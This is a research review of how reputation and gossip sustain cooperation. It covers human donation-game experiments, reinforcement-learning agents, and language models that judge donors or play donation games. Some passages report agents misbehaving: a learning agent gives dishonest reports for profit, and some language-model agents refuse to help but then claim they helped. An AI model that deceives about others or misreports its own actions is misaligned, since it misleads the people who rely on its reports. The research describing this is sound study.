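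Whether sharing makes opinions more accurate depends on how people combine them. In Kawakatsu and colleagues' model, gossipers copy one another without comparing reports. If two people in a hundred wrongly think Ben is bad, and gossip continues until everyone agrees, there is a 2% chance that everyone will think he is bad, so the expected error is unchanged. An institution can do better by pooling separate judgements. If three members each have a 2% chance of misjudging Ben and the majority decides, the institution misjudges him about once in 850 cases. The extra members don't help, however, if all three rely on the same false report. *Evaluating mechanisms that could support credible reputations and cooperation* argues that gossip can explain cooperation only if it carries real information, and examines cross-checking as a way to keep it credible.

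People who know that a shared record is wrong also have little reason to act on what they know. Suppose Dora saw Ben help somebody, but the institution has published a bad reputation for him. With b = 5 and c = 1, she is in the position Carl was in with Bob. Helping would leave her 1 worse off than refusing under simple standing and 6 worse off under stern judging. Ben therefore has to wait until his next turn as a donor, when he can regain a good reputation by following the norm if the institution judges him correctly.

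## Which rules people use in experiments

Theorists can work out which norms would sustain cooperation, but not which ones people follow. The latter is still a recurring question in the experimental literature, according to *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct* (Peña, Garcia and Handfield, 2026).

In an early experiment, Wedekind and Milinski (2000, *Cooperation through image scoring in humans*) tested whether people who give also receive more. Eight groups of ten Swiss students played under pseudonyms, six times as donor and six times as recipient, and knew that direct reciprocity was impossible. Helping cost the donor 2 francs and gave the recipient 4. Before each decision, the donor saw all of the recipient's earlier choices. Milinski (2016, *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*) reports that in seven of the eight groups, recipients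 who got money had higher average scores than those who got none. Students who seldom gave helped only people with very high scores.

This fits image scoring and standing equally well, because someone who usually helps has a good reputation under both. The two rules differ on people like Ann, who refused to help Bob because he had a bad reputation.

### A planted refuser

Milinski, Semmann and colleagues (2001), in *Cooperation through indirect reciprocity*, designed an experiment around the disagreement between standing and image scoring. In each of 23 groups of seven, one person had secret instructions to refuse to help every time, so anyone who refused to help this person had a good excuse. Players who judge by standing should accept that excuse, while players who use image scoring should ignore it.

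Participants mostly ignored whether a refusal was justified. Over 16 rounds, donors who had met the player who never gave were themselves refused almost as often as image scoring predicts, and much more often than standing predicts. These donors also made up for refusing him by giving more to everyone else. They would have had no need to do so if they expected others to excuse the refusal, although some may have given more because refusing him had saved them money.

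In 12 of the groups, donors could see the past choices of the people their recipient had dealt with, as well as the recipient's own. In the other 11, they saw only the recipient's. This made no obvious difference, but the comparison is weak evidence about whether people care about context because, as Milinski points out, all the players had watched every earlier interaction anyway. The way players treated the donors is stronger evidence.

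### Whether people ask whom somebody refused

Tateishi and Imada (2026), in *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, review the later experiments and call the evidence on second-order information mixed.

Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2005), in *Cooperation among strangers with limited information about reputation*, found that information about recipients' past choices increased giving. Their 192 students played 14 rounds and never met the same partner twice. Some donors knew nothing about the recipient, some knew the recipient's last choice (first-order information), and some also knew the last choice of the person the recipient had given to or refused (second-order information). Help was worth $1.25 to the recipient and cost the donor either $0.25 or $0.75. At the higher cost, both sessions with second-order information had more giving than both sessions with first-order information,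 which had more than both sessions with none. That order would occur by chance about once in 90 times. At the lower cost, second-order information again produced the most giving, but first-order information had no clear effect. According to Tateishi and Imada, donors in this experiment gave more often to people who had refused a refuser than to people who had refused a giver.

When people have to request the information, many don't. In *Indirect punishment and generosity towards strangers* (Ule, Schram and colleagues, 2009), 140 people played 100 rounds. Donors saw the recipient's last three choices and, for a small fee, could see what the recipient had known when making them. In one version, 50% of participants with an identifiable strategy used image scoring and 25% used standing. In the other, where donors could pay 50 to take 250 from a recipient, the figures were 45% and 25%.

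Ule and colleagues also checked whether discriminating pays. Helping cost 200 and was worth only 250 to the recipient, which in theory leaves little room for error. In the version without harmful punishment, defectors earned an average of 21.0 units and discriminators who only rewarded earned 13.3. With harmful punishment, defectors earned 10.2 and these discriminators 14.5, even though donors chose to harm someone only 3.4% of the time. (The second difference is less certain, with a 7% probability of a gap at least that large arising by chance.)

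*Reputation-based cooperation* (Swakman, Molleman and colleagues, 2016) used the same stakes with 160 people and found more interest in context. Donors saw the recipient's last three choices and could ask for the context of one of them, either for free or for 5 points. They did so in about a third of their decisions, most often when the recipient's record was mixed. Of these requests, 62.5% were about refusals when the information was free, and 87.5% when it cost points.

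The answers affected donors' decisions. Swakman and colleagues estimated that when a recipient had refused to help someone, the recipient's odds of receiving help were about 16 times higher if that person's record showed three refusals than if it showed three acts of help. The person's record mattered less when the recipient had helped them. The odds were then about 2.8 times higher if the person had always helped others than if they had never helped.

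Even so, the most common strategy was to judge recipients only by how often they had helped. A minority consistently used second-order information, and all but one of them rewarded justified refusals, as standing requires. The exception rewarded people for helping those who deserved it, which is closer to stern judging.

Okada, Yamamoto and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence of selective inattention in reputation-based cooperation*, found a similar asymmetry among 152 students in Japan. If students first learned that a recipient had helped, it didn't matter whom the recipient had helped. If they learned that the recipient had refused to help, they were more likely to help the recipient when the person refused had a poor record. Excusing justified refusals brought the students no advantage, because their partners were computer programs that, at most, counted how often a student had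 helped.

### How people rate a justified refusal

In other experiments, people rate a donor they have only read about. In *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity*, Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani (2020) gave each of three groups of 200 people a different story. In one, a restaurant worker asks a colleague to take over a night shift. In another, someone asks a neighbour for personal advice, and the third describes a donation game. The table gives the median ratings, calculated from their regression results, on a scale from 3 to 15.

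| Donor's act | Night shift | Advice | Donation game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a good recipient | 13 | 13 | 11 |
| Helps a bad recipient (Carl) | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| Refuses a bad recipient (Ann) | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Refuses a good recipient | 6 | 6 | 8 |

Ann's median rating is exactly at the midpoint in all three stories. If some participants had been image scorers and the rest had followed standing, her ratings should have formed two peaks, one low and one high. Instead they formed a single peak in the middle, so many people seem to share a neutral view of her. Carl was rated almost as highly as someone who helped a good person, which is hard to reconcile with stern judging or shunning.

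*Gradual reputation dynamics evolve and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity* (Yamamoto, Okada and Suzuki, 2025) reports a larger experiment in which the donor had a reputation too. It collected 1,850 responses to 18 versions of the night-shift story, in which each character was well liked, disliked or unknown. Participants' ratings fell into three levels, which the researchers interpret as good, neutral and bad. Helping moved a donor up one level and refusing moved them down one, unless they were already at the top or bottom. The exception was refusing a bad recipient, which left the donor's reputation unchanged, so Ann stays good if she was well liked and bad if she was disliked.

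The researchers see this as an extension of the standing norm, which is L1 in the leading eight. They simulated a population that used it, in which the recipient of help gained three times what the helper gave up. When 2% of attempts to help failed and 2% of players were random newcomers, almost everyone ended up helping. With 5% failures and 1% newcomers, the population got stuck helping only players with neutral reputations, and the rate of help stayed at about a third. The simulations didn't include assessment errors.

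These ratings fit less well with a prediction by Peña and colleagues, who examined 1,048,576 combinations of action rule and assessment rule in several types of game, assuming public assessment. In every highly stable and cooperative combination, observers approved of exactly what followers of the action rule would do. Peña and colleagues expect real populations to show the same consistency, so people who would refuse to help Bob should disapprove of a well-regarded Carl for helping him. Yamamoto's participants approved of Carl instead. Under four of the leading eight, observers also approve of Carl, but Peña and colleagues find that unconditional helpers can invade those four in some games other than the donation game.

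### Why the results differ

Milinski and colleagues suggested that standing may demand too much working memory, because an observer judging Ann must remember Bob's past as well as hers. Milinski later added that missing just one in a series of earlier refusals can make it impossible to judge Ann. By contrast, someone with an image score of +15 still has a good score even if observers missed a few of their choices.

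Memory could explain why people pay more attention to context when they rate a single act than when they play a long game, a possibility that Tateishi and Imada raised but didn't test. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because image scoring was still the most common approach in Ule's and Swakman's experiments, where the computer displayed whatever information donors requested.

Yamamoto and colleagues (2025) suggest that people may also be reluctant to praise punishment. Milinski similarly notes in a review that people gain a better reputation by rewarding others but not by punishing them, even when the punishment is justified.

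Some of the conflicting results would be compatible if people viewed justified refusal as neutral. They would rate Ann below people who help but above people who refuse someone good. An experiment that compares her with helpers would then find that people penalise her, and one that compares her with other refusers would find that they excuse her. This doesn't fully explain the 2001 result, because the penalty there was nearly as large as image scoring predicts.

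### Other settings and other groups

People also carry reputations from one setting into another. Milinski describes an experiment in which groups of six alternated between a donation game and a game where they could pay into a shared fund. Players who didn't contribute to the fund received less help in the next donation round. Contributions stayed high until players learned there would be no more donation rounds, and then collapsed. In a related experiment, each player had two pseudonyms in the fund game but used only one of them in the donation game. Players contributed much more to the fund under the pseudonym they used in both games.

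Group membership might limit how far people apply these rules. According to the theory of group-bounded indirect reciprocity, people assume by default that members of their own group share a reputation system with them, but don't necessarily assume this about outsiders. Tateishi and Imada therefore expected people to pay more attention to second-order information when judging their own group. They divided 604 participants in Japan into two groups according to whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. Each participant rated 16 donors from 0 to 100. The donors and recipients came from either group, and the recipients had either given five times out of five or never given.

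Participants rated donors about 16 points lower for refusing a good recipient than for refusing a bad one. This difference was about the same whether the donor and recipient were both in the participant's own group or both in the other group. Participants rated donors about 4 points higher for helping a good recipient than for helping a bad one, and this difference was 6 points larger when both people were in the participant's own group than when both were in the other group (95% interval 3.3 to 8.8). Participants also rated donors about 4 points higher overall when both people were in the participant's own group.

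So people judged outsiders by much the same rules as insiders, with a modest bias. The experiment may overstate how much people normally use second-order information, because participants had to answer a question about the recipient's record correctly before they could rate the donor. The groups were also arbitrary and had no history of conflict, so the bias between real groups may be larger or smaller.

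One result contradicts the ratings. Participants said they were more willing to give to donors who had refused a good recipient than to donors who had refused a bad one. Tateishi and Imada have no clear explanation, but they speculate that participants disliked recipients who seemed too generous. They also note that no real money was involved.

### What a system trained on these judgements might learn

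None of these experiments trained an AI system, so their implications for AI are an inference. A system trained to reproduce human judgements would probably learn a mixture of rules instead of a single norm from the theory, and the mixture would depend on the data. A system trained on ratings like those in Yamamoto's experiments would learn to treat Ann's refusal as neutral, while one trained on records of whom people actually helped would more often learn to count refusals and ignore the reasons for them.

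A system trained on human ratings would also learn any group bias in them. If most of the raters came from one group, the system could favour that group even when working for someone outside it. The raters' culture could matter too, and the participants in Yamamoto's and Tateishi and Imada's studies were all recruited in Japan. The stability results for the leading eight would not automatically apply to such a system, because they assume that everybody judges by the same norm.

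## Reputation in agents trained by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement-learning agents learn from the results of their own choices instead of copying human judgements. In games like the donation game, they usually learn not to help.

### Why learners settle on refusal

Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021) found in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* that a good norm is not enough to prevent this. In their simulations, 10 agents met in random pairs and played a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player is donor and recipient at the same time. A central observer judged everyone by the stern judging norm and misjudged one case in a thousand. Each agent learned from its own payoffs what to expect from helping or refusing, and usually chose whichever had the higher expected payoff.

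When the benefit was 5 times the cost, these agents cooperated barely more than they did under a norm that gave everyone a bad reputation. Evolutionary models predict at least 70% cooperation at that ratio for a population of this size. When the benefit was 10 times the cost, cooperation reached about 40%.

Universal refusal is stable among reinforcement learners, as it is in evolutionary models. Learners end up refusing everyone because at first nobody treats good and bad partners differently. In evolutionary models, players can become discriminators by chance and others can copy them, but a reinforcement learner has to discover this strategy from its own payoffs while its partners are also changing.

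The c/b threshold also gives the share of discriminators needed for cooperation to take hold. If an agent's other partners ignore reputation, helping brings it a net gain only when discriminators make up more than c/b of all its partners, which is one fifth when b is 5 times c. Anastassacos and colleagues found almost exactly this threshold. When they fixed 20% of the agents as discriminators, the others suddenly began to cooperate reliably. They became discriminators rather than unconditional helpers because stern judging penalises agents that help recipients with bad reputations.

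The team also rewarded agents partly for how well their strategy would do against a copy of itself. This raised cooperation, but to no more than 75%, because some agents learned to help partners labelled good and others learned to help partners labelled bad. Combining this reward with only 5% fixed discriminators produced at least 90% cooperation.

Learning was much harder when agents also had to learn how to assign reputations. Even with half the population fixed and the extra reward in place, cooperation reached only 80%. In about three quarters of cases, the learners settled on image scoring, which was also the most common approach among people in several of the experiments above.

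### Other ways to add reputation

Some researchers put reputation directly into the reward. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021) did this in Clean Up, a game in which a whole group benefits from work that individuals would rather leave to others. Groups of people cooperated when they could identify each other and track reputations, but not when they were anonymous. Groups of agents with a built-in motivation to have a good reputation showed the same difference. In a later account, *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) add that groups of people and groups of agents both solved the problem by taking turns, although other solutions were available.

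Ren, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced LR2, a method in which agents learn how to assess their neighbours, and the neighbours' assessments change each agent's reward. Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning*, tested a version that multiplies an agent's payoff by ½ + ½ × its reputation. They object that an agent with a better reputation loses more reward when it helps someone who gives nothing back. If the help lowers its payoff by 1, its reward falls by 0.5 if its reputation is 0, but by 1 if its reputation is 1. However, Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026), in *The Reciprocity Gradient*, report that LR2's published code adds reputation to the payoff by default instead of multiplying by it. The objection doesn't apply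 to that version.

Song and colleagues' own method, COOPER, has no reputation reward. Each agent learns how to assess others and how to act on those assessments. It learns mainly from payoffs, although a training term also draws its opinions towards its neighbours' average. Groups of 10 such agents learned to cooperate, while agents trained by a standard method without reputation learned to defect. Cooperation fell when the agents couldn't gossip, and never emerged when they couldn't update their opinions from their own dealings.

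The norms that emerged differed from the leading eight. When all agents could gossip with one another, they tended to refuse partners they had just cooperated with and help those they had just refused, which is closer to taking turns than to rewarding good behaviour. Song and colleagues also placed a single COOPER agent among partners with fixed strategies. It helped unconditional helpers slightly less than the others, because they would help it anyway, but it didn't refuse them altogether because that would have damaged its reputation.

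Smit and Santos (2024) used a fixed norm, as Anastassacos and colleagues had. Song and colleagues report that this study showed the norm could promote fairness as well as cooperation. In *Emergence of cooperation* (2026), reputation instead affects how agents use social information when they learn, without directly rewarding them for cooperating.

### Gossip Agents: reputation as part of the reward

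In *Gossip Agents*, Wu and Silva combine a fixed assessment rule with a reputation reward, and vary how far opinions travel. Each round has five steps:

1. An agent that sees another behave well or badly records +1 or −1. If it sees nothing relevant, its opinion stays the same.
2. It takes a weighted average of its old opinion and the new observation. For example, if the old opinion is 0.5 and has a weight of 0.9, one bad act lowers it to 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.35.
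3. It replaces its opinion with the average opinion of all agents within a certain distance, called the broadcast radius. If two neighbours hold opinions of 0.65 and 0.8, the average is 0.6.
4. The program averages the whole population's opinions of each agent, and then averages the most recent results to get the agent's reputation.
5. Each agent receives its ordinary payoff plus its reputation, which lies between −1 and +1.

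Agents rely on what they have seen themselves when the radius is zero, and everyone shares opinions with everyone else when it is infinite. The evolutionary model described earlier was used to study how much gossip makes a norm stable. Here the assessment rule is fixed, and the agents learn how to behave under it.

The first test was a prisoner's dilemma with 15 agents, reshuffled into groups of five every round. Agents approved of anyone who cooperated. They disapproved of defectors only when they were cooperating themselves, so two defectors formed no opinion of each other. Agents with reputations cooperated in about 95% of rounds, while agents without reputations consistently defected.

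The reward alone could explain most of this. In this game, defecting always adds 1 to a player's payoff, whatever the others do, while falling from the best reputation to the worst takes away 2. Once most agents cooperate, an agent does better by cooperating too, even if nobody treats badly reputed agents differently. Agents could see their opinions of the others in their group, but they had to make one choice for the whole group, so they couldn't help one member and refuse another. The result therefore provides little evidence about indirect reciprocity.

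The broadcast radius made hardly any difference to cooperation in this game. Wu and Silva suggest that agents met so many others that they had little to learn from gossip. The reward may also explain the result, because it uses the whole population's average opinion at every radius, and sharing opinions with everyone hardly changes that average.

Harvest is a more demanding test. Ten agents collect apples on a grid, and apples grow back faster where more of them remain. If agents strip a patch completely, nothing grows there again. Agents can also fire a beam that temporarily removes another agent from the game. In earlier research without reputation, agents first exhausted the apples and then learned to remove competitors with the beam.

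Wu and Silva's agents got a bad mark for eating one of the last two apples in view, and a good mark for leaving one that was within reach. They also got a bad mark for firing at another agent, unless that agent's reputation was negative.

Without reputation, the average agent's harvest peaked at about 67 apples per episode and then fell to about 50. With reputation, it exceeded 110 at every broadcast radius and was highest when everyone shared opinions. Over training, agents without reputation also began collecting their apples earlier in the episode, with the average collection time moving from step 480 out of 1,000 to around step 260. Wider sharing led agents to spread their harvest over more of the episode.

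However, sharing opinions with everyone made the harvest less equal. Wu and Silva suggest that the entire population targeted agents with bad reputations, removing them so often that they had little chance to recover. Local gossip avoided most of this inequality and kept most of the gains in sustainability.

Some of those targets may not have deserved their reputations. Under another assessment rule, an agent that sees no apples gives a bad mark to every agent in view. An agent that wanders into a bare patch therefore gets the same mark as the one that stripped it. Wu and Silva found that wider sharing made the beam hit agents with bad reputations more often, but they didn't measure how often those agents had done anything wrong. The beam also benefits whoever fires it, because it removes a competitor for apples. The norm thus allows agents to harm others for their own gain, as long as the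 victim has a bad reputation.

### The Reciprocity Gradient: learning to act and to gossip

Lin and colleagues removed the reputation reward, so their learner receives only its payoff from a donation game. Donors can give any amount between 0 and 1. After each donation, the recipient adds a report, also between 0 and 1, to the donor's public record. The learner has to work out how much to give and what to report, without being told that a high report means approval.

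Most reinforcement-learning methods try many choices and look for a pattern in the payoffs. That is difficult here because the reward for an act comes later, from somebody else, and depends on a third person's report. Lin and colleagues' learner instead uses public observations to model how each of the others gives and reports. It then uses calculus to calculate how a small change in its own behaviour would affect its later income.

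For example, suppose giving 0.1 more improves the recipient's report by 0.08, and this report makes up a quarter of the learner's reputation. The learner's reputation then rises by 0.02. If the next donor gives 0.02 more in response, and b = 10 and c = 1 as in most of the experiments, the learner gains 0.2 for giving up 0.1. The method adds up all such effects over an episode, including those that pass through several agents' reputations. It also adds up the effects of the learner's reports, which influence how the agents they describe behave and how others treat those agents.

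In the main experiment, the learner had two partners. One never gave anything. The other gave more when both its own reputation and the recipient's were high, so the learner could profit by earning a good reputation and praising this partner. The learner consistently achieved 99% of the payoff from full cooperation in all 20 runs. Standard methods reached 69% to 80% and learned to treat everyone the same.

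The learner learned to give generously to recipients above a certain reputation and very little to those below it. Its reports were low for donors who gave little and rose steeply for those who gave more. In this report's terms, it became a discriminator whose reports resemble image scoring. The comparison is loose because Lin and colleagues chose partners that made such behaviour profitable.

With other partners, the learner could sometimes earn more by reporting dishonestly. In one experiment, the partners reported donations accurately and gave in proportion to the recipient's reputation. The learner gave everyone the highest possible report, whatever they had done, because better reputations led to more giving and some of it came back to the learner. In a prisoner's dilemma against two stern judges, it averaged 3.62 points per round, more than the 3 it would have earned from mutual cooperation.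 It gained the extra points by occasionally defecting against partners with good reputations, before their reports lowered its own reputation.

Learning to gossip also depended on meeting the same partners again. When each donor met each recipient only once per episode, the learner's payoff in the main experiment fell from 98% to 80% of the full-cooperation level. In all seven runs it learned to give everyone the same report, although in six it still adjusted its giving to the recipient's reputation. Models of indirect reciprocity usually exclude repeated meetings, so the learner did not learn to provide useful reports under their standard assumptions.

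In these experiments, a single learner joins a population whose behaviour never changes, so it doesn't face the problem that Anastassacos and colleagues' agents couldn't overcome. Those agents were all learning at once and had nobody to reward their first attempts at helping.

### Seeking a good reputation and using other people's

An agent seeks reputation if it changes its behavior to be well thought of, and uses reputation if it treats others differently according to theirs. Ada sought reputation when she helped Ben in order to protect her income, and Dan used Ada's reputation when he refused her. The agents in McKee et al. and Ren et al. have a direct reason to seek reputation because it is part of their reward. The table compares the experiments in which agents can also use other agents' reputations.

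| Experiment | Why a good reputation pays | What agents can do with others' reputations |
|---|---|---|
| Anastassacos and colleagues | Later partners may help | Decide whether to help |
| Song and colleagues | Later partners may help | Decide whether to help |
| Wu and Silva, prisoner's dilemma | It is part of the reward | Make one choice for a whole group |
| Wu and Silva, Harvest | It is part of the reward | Choose whom to remove from the game |
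| Lin and colleagues | Later partners may give more | Decide how much to give and what to report |

The agents in these experiments can all gain from having a good reputation. None of the experiments tests an assistant that considers other people's reputations when deciding how considerate to be, but doesn't seek a good reputation for itself. The results can therefore help predict how self-interested agents will behave in a reputation system, but they don't help decide whether an assistant that already cares about people should care less about some of them.

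The recipients of help are also all programs. McKee and colleagues studied people, but they compared groups of people with groups of agents and didn't ask agents to decide which people to help. Language-model agents, covered in the next section, come closer to that situation.

These experiments also leave out disputes about what happened. Anastassacos and colleagues allow rare assessment errors, and Wu and Silva's agents sometimes hold conflicting opinions because they have seen different things. But Wu and Silva assume that everyone gossips truthfully, and an agent with a bad mark can't contest it. If Ben refused to help because he had nothing to give, he can't explain that to any of these agents.

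## Language models as judges and as helpers

Unlike the agents in those experiments, a language model can read Ben's explanation and take it into account. It can also judge others without first being trained in a game, because it has learned from text in which people praise and blame each other.

Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, asked 21 models, from Llama 2 (2023) to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), to judge donors. In each prompt, the researchers named two people, told the model whether it had previously thought the recipient good or bad and whether the donor had chosen to help, and asked for a one-word opinion of the donor, "good" or "bad". They combined 16 names, nine contexts and five wordings of the story to produce 43,200 prompts, or 10,800 for each of the four cases that a second-order norm distinguishes.

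### Agreement about good recipients, disagreement about bad ones

When the recipient had a good reputation, nearly all the models agreed. Nineteen of them approved practically every time the donor helped, and the other two approved at least 84% of the time. Twenty disapproved of at least three quarters of refusals. The exception was the smaller version of Llama 2, which approved of 85% of refusals and rated almost everyone as good.

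When the recipient was bad, the models disagreed widely. The table shows how often nine of them approved of Carl, who helped Bob, and of Ann, who refused.

| Model | Year | Approves of Carl | Approves of Ann | Nearest rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 2024 | 100% | 3% | Image scoring |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2024 | 96% | 14% | Image scoring |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 100% | 69% | Between image scoring and simple standing |
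| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 100% | 62% | Between image scoring and simple standing |
| DeepSeek R1 | 2025 | 84% | 68% | Simple standing, loosely |
| Grok 2 | 2024 | 72% | 51% | None |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2024 | 62% | 70% | None |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2024 | 46% | 1% | Between image scoring and shunning |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2024 | 27% | 83% | Stern judging |

Across all 21 models, the average approval rate was 99% for helping a good recipient, 88% for helping a bad one, 42% for refusing a bad one and 10% for refusing a good one. The people in Yamamoto and colleagues' experiments ranked the four acts in much the same order, with Carl near the top and Ann in the middle. One would expect this similarity if models pick up their norms from human judgements, but Pires and colleagues didn't test where the norms came from. Many people felt neutral about Ann, but the prompts offered the models no neutral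 answer. A model with an approval rate near one half called her good in some versions of the story and bad in others.

In most families of models, newer and larger versions moved from image scoring towards simple standing. GPT-3.5 Turbo approved of Ann 31% of the time and GPT-4o 69%. Part of the increase was general leniency, since GPT-4o also approved of 20% of refusals to help someone good, up from 3%. But the gap between the two approval rates widened from 28 to 49 percentage points, so the recipient's reputation also mattered more. The Llama and Gemma families didn't follow the trend. Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, both from 2024, gave almost completely opposite judgments of Ann.

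Claude 3.7 Sonnet often declined to answer on the grounds that it had too little information, mostly when the donor had refused to help or the story didn't say what helping would involve for either person. Phi-4 behaved similarly. Pires and colleagues counted these answers as invalid and left them out, so the figures for both models cover only the cases they judged. Declining may well be the better answer when an assistant knows only one sentence about a stranger.

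### What these verdicts would do to cooperation

Pires and colleagues then simulated 100 people who consult the same model about every act they see and adopt its verdict. As in earlier simulations, each person could always help, never help or discriminate, and tended to copy whoever earned more. The benefit of help was 5 times its cost, and 1% of attempts to help and 1% of assessments went wrong.

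With public assessment, donors helped in about 96% of encounters under stern judging, 75% under simple standing, 51% under image scoring and 24% under shunning. Under most of the models' norms, donors helped in 50% to 75% of encounters. Llama 3.3 70B's norm, the only one close to stern judging, produced the most cooperation.

With private assessment, Llama 3.3 70B fell from first place to almost no cooperation. Only norms close to image scoring, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku's, kept cooperation at a moderate level. As in the earlier models, stern judging fails here because it can't repair disagreements. Consulting the same language model doesn't solve this, because each observer tells it their own opinion of Bob.

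Grok 2 and Gemini 1.5 Pro are more surprising, because both sustained high cooperation when reputations were public even though neither has a recognisable rule for bad recipients. The stability condition for second-order norms explains much of this. With b = 5 and c = 1, discriminators are stable if helping raises the chance of a good reputation by more than 0.2 when the recipient is good and by less than 0.2 when the recipient is bad. For bad recipients, stability therefore depends on the difference between Carl's and Ann's chances of a good verdict, whether both chances are high or both are near 50%.

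The gap is −0.08 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 0.22 for Grok 2, which narrowly misses the threshold. Of the 21 norms, only those of Gemini 1.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3.3 70B satisfy both halves of the condition. GPT-4o's gap is 0.31, so a donor who meets Bob gains about 1.6 in reputation by giving up 1 to help him. She therefore does best by helping everybody, which lets defectors exploit her. Pires and colleagues also attribute GPT-4o's low level of cooperation to the way its norm excuses some refusals to help good recipients.

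So a judge can be good for cooperation overall while treating individuals arbitrarily. If Grok 2 were the judge, Ann's reputation would depend on little more than chance, but she would live in a fairly cooperative population.

Pires and colleagues assume in their simulation that everybody accepts the model's opinion. They cite evidence that language models can influence people's judgements, but say that researchers have hardly studied whether this extends to judging who was cooperative. They also assume there is only one model. If Cora consulted Llama 3.3 70B and Eve consulted Claude 3.5 Haiku, they would usually disagree about Ann even if they agreed about Bob.

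### Names, circumstances and instructions

The 16 names were typical of men and women from four regions: the West, East Asia, sub-Saharan Africa, and the Middle East and North Africa. On average, the models were more likely to approve of a woman who refused to help a man, and less likely to approve of a man who refused to help a woman. When donor and recipient were the same gender, the verdicts stayed close to the average. The regions suggested by the names also affected the verdicts, particularly when the two people seemed to come from different regions.

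The largest of these differences was almost 10%. A good reputation is worth 5 in the simulated population, so if Ada's name makes a good verdict 10 percentage points less likely, she loses an average of 0.5 each time she acts, half of what she gives up to help somebody.

The circumstances made a bigger difference. Some stories specified a need, such as money for food, and said that the recipient would gain more than the donor gave up. The models were almost 40% less likely to approve of refusing a bad recipient in these stories than in stories that only mentioned a request for help. Many people would draw the same distinction, because leaving somebody hungry is worse than turning down a vague request, whereas a name is no reason to judge a refusal differently.

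Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Small changed their verdicts least between versions of the story. Grok 2 and Llama 3.3 70B were among the models that changed theirs most, so the norm that did best with public reputations was also one of the most sensitive to irrelevant details.

Pires and colleagues tried to steer four of the models by adding a sentence to the prompt. In one version, they told the model that its opinion could affect whether others helped in future, and that the goal was to maximise cooperation. This moved the models towards image scoring. Gemini 1.5 Pro's approval of Carl rose from 62% to 87%, and its approval of Ann fell from 70% to 44%.

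That instruction would defeat its own purpose if reputations were public, according to the stability condition. The gap between Carl and Ann would become 0.43, so a donor who helped Bob would give up 1 and gain about 2.1 in reputation, and discriminators would no longer be stable. If reputations were private, the change would be an improvement, because image scoring copes best with disagreement. A model that aims to maximise cooperation therefore needs information about how widely people share its verdicts, which the prompt didn't include.

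Other instructions had less predictable effects. Asking the model what it would have done in the donor's place raised Phi-4's approval of Ann from 53% to 84%, but made Llama 3.1 8B harsher towards donors who helped. Asking what would happen to cooperation if everybody judged in the same way cut Llama 3.1 8B's approval of people who helped a good recipient from 85% to 2%, and the model then condemned almost everyone, whatever they did.

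### Agents that help because others will hear about it

Unlike a judge who approves of Carl, a helper has to give something up. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, language-model agents play the donation game themselves, and no pair meets twice. Their prompts describe them as self-interested, rational and far-sighted, and the game as continuing indefinitely. A payoff in the next round counts for 99% as much as one received now.

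In one version, only the recipient learns what the donor did, so a donor gains nothing by helping. In the other, the recipient uses a system called ALIGN to post a message about the donor in a permanent public log, choosing one of five tones from praise to harsh criticism. The table shows how often donors helped.

| Model | Year | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 2024 | 36% | 99% |
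| Llama 4 Maverick | 2025 | 0% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, without reasoning | 2025 | 0% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2025 | 8% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, with reasoning | 2025 | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 2025 | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2025 | 0% | 69% |

Gossip increased cooperation in every model. The three lowest figures in the last column are imprecise because each rests on only five runs, which differed greatly. The runs were also short, with each agent acting as donor only four times, although the agents believed the game had no end.

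The last four models in the table, which the researchers class as reasoning models, helped for the same reason as Ada. They never helped when nobody would hear about it. When the game had a known last round, they mostly refused even with gossip, as game theory predicts. A good name is worthless in the last round, so there is no reason to protect it in the round before, and so on back to the start. Some of the other models went on helping in these games. In their gossip, the reasoning models usually criticised donors who refused, while the others mostly described refusals in neutral terms.

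These results show that the models can work out when a reputation benefits them. Because the models were prompted to pursue only their own payoff, the results are not evidence of how considerate they are.

The researchers then added an agent that never helped and never posted a message. The others helped it less and less as reports about it accumulated. In Milinski and colleagues' experiment, people who refused to help a planted player who never helped others received less help themselves. Here, donors who refused the planted agent got no bad reports, because only recipients post messages and this one never did. The experiment therefore didn't test whether the agents would excuse a justified refusal.

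A harder test included two liars, who never helped anyone but praised each other and spread false criticism of everyone else. With most of the models, the ordinary agents still earned more on average than the liars. The ordinary agents compared the reports with their own experience, discounted the false criticism and stopped helping agents that kept refusing to help. That defence requires some experience of the people concerned, which a model usually lacks when it reads a false claim about a real stranger.

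In another variant, donors could post reports about their own behaviour. The stronger reasoning models mostly helped and reported it honestly. Some weaker models refused to help but claimed they had, which lowered their payoffs.

### Why reputation achieved less in CoopEval

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, got much weaker results from reputation. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B and two settings of Gemini 3 Flash, all from 2025, along with GPT-4o from May 2024. The models played four games in which each player gains by letting the others down, including the prisoner's dilemma. The table shows their average payoffs on a scale where 0 means everybody defects and 1 means everybody cooperates.

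| What agents could rely on | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.07 |
| The partner's recent record | 0.32 |
| The partner's record and the records of its past partners | 0.23 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 |
| A mediator that plays for everyone who delegates to it | 0.70 |
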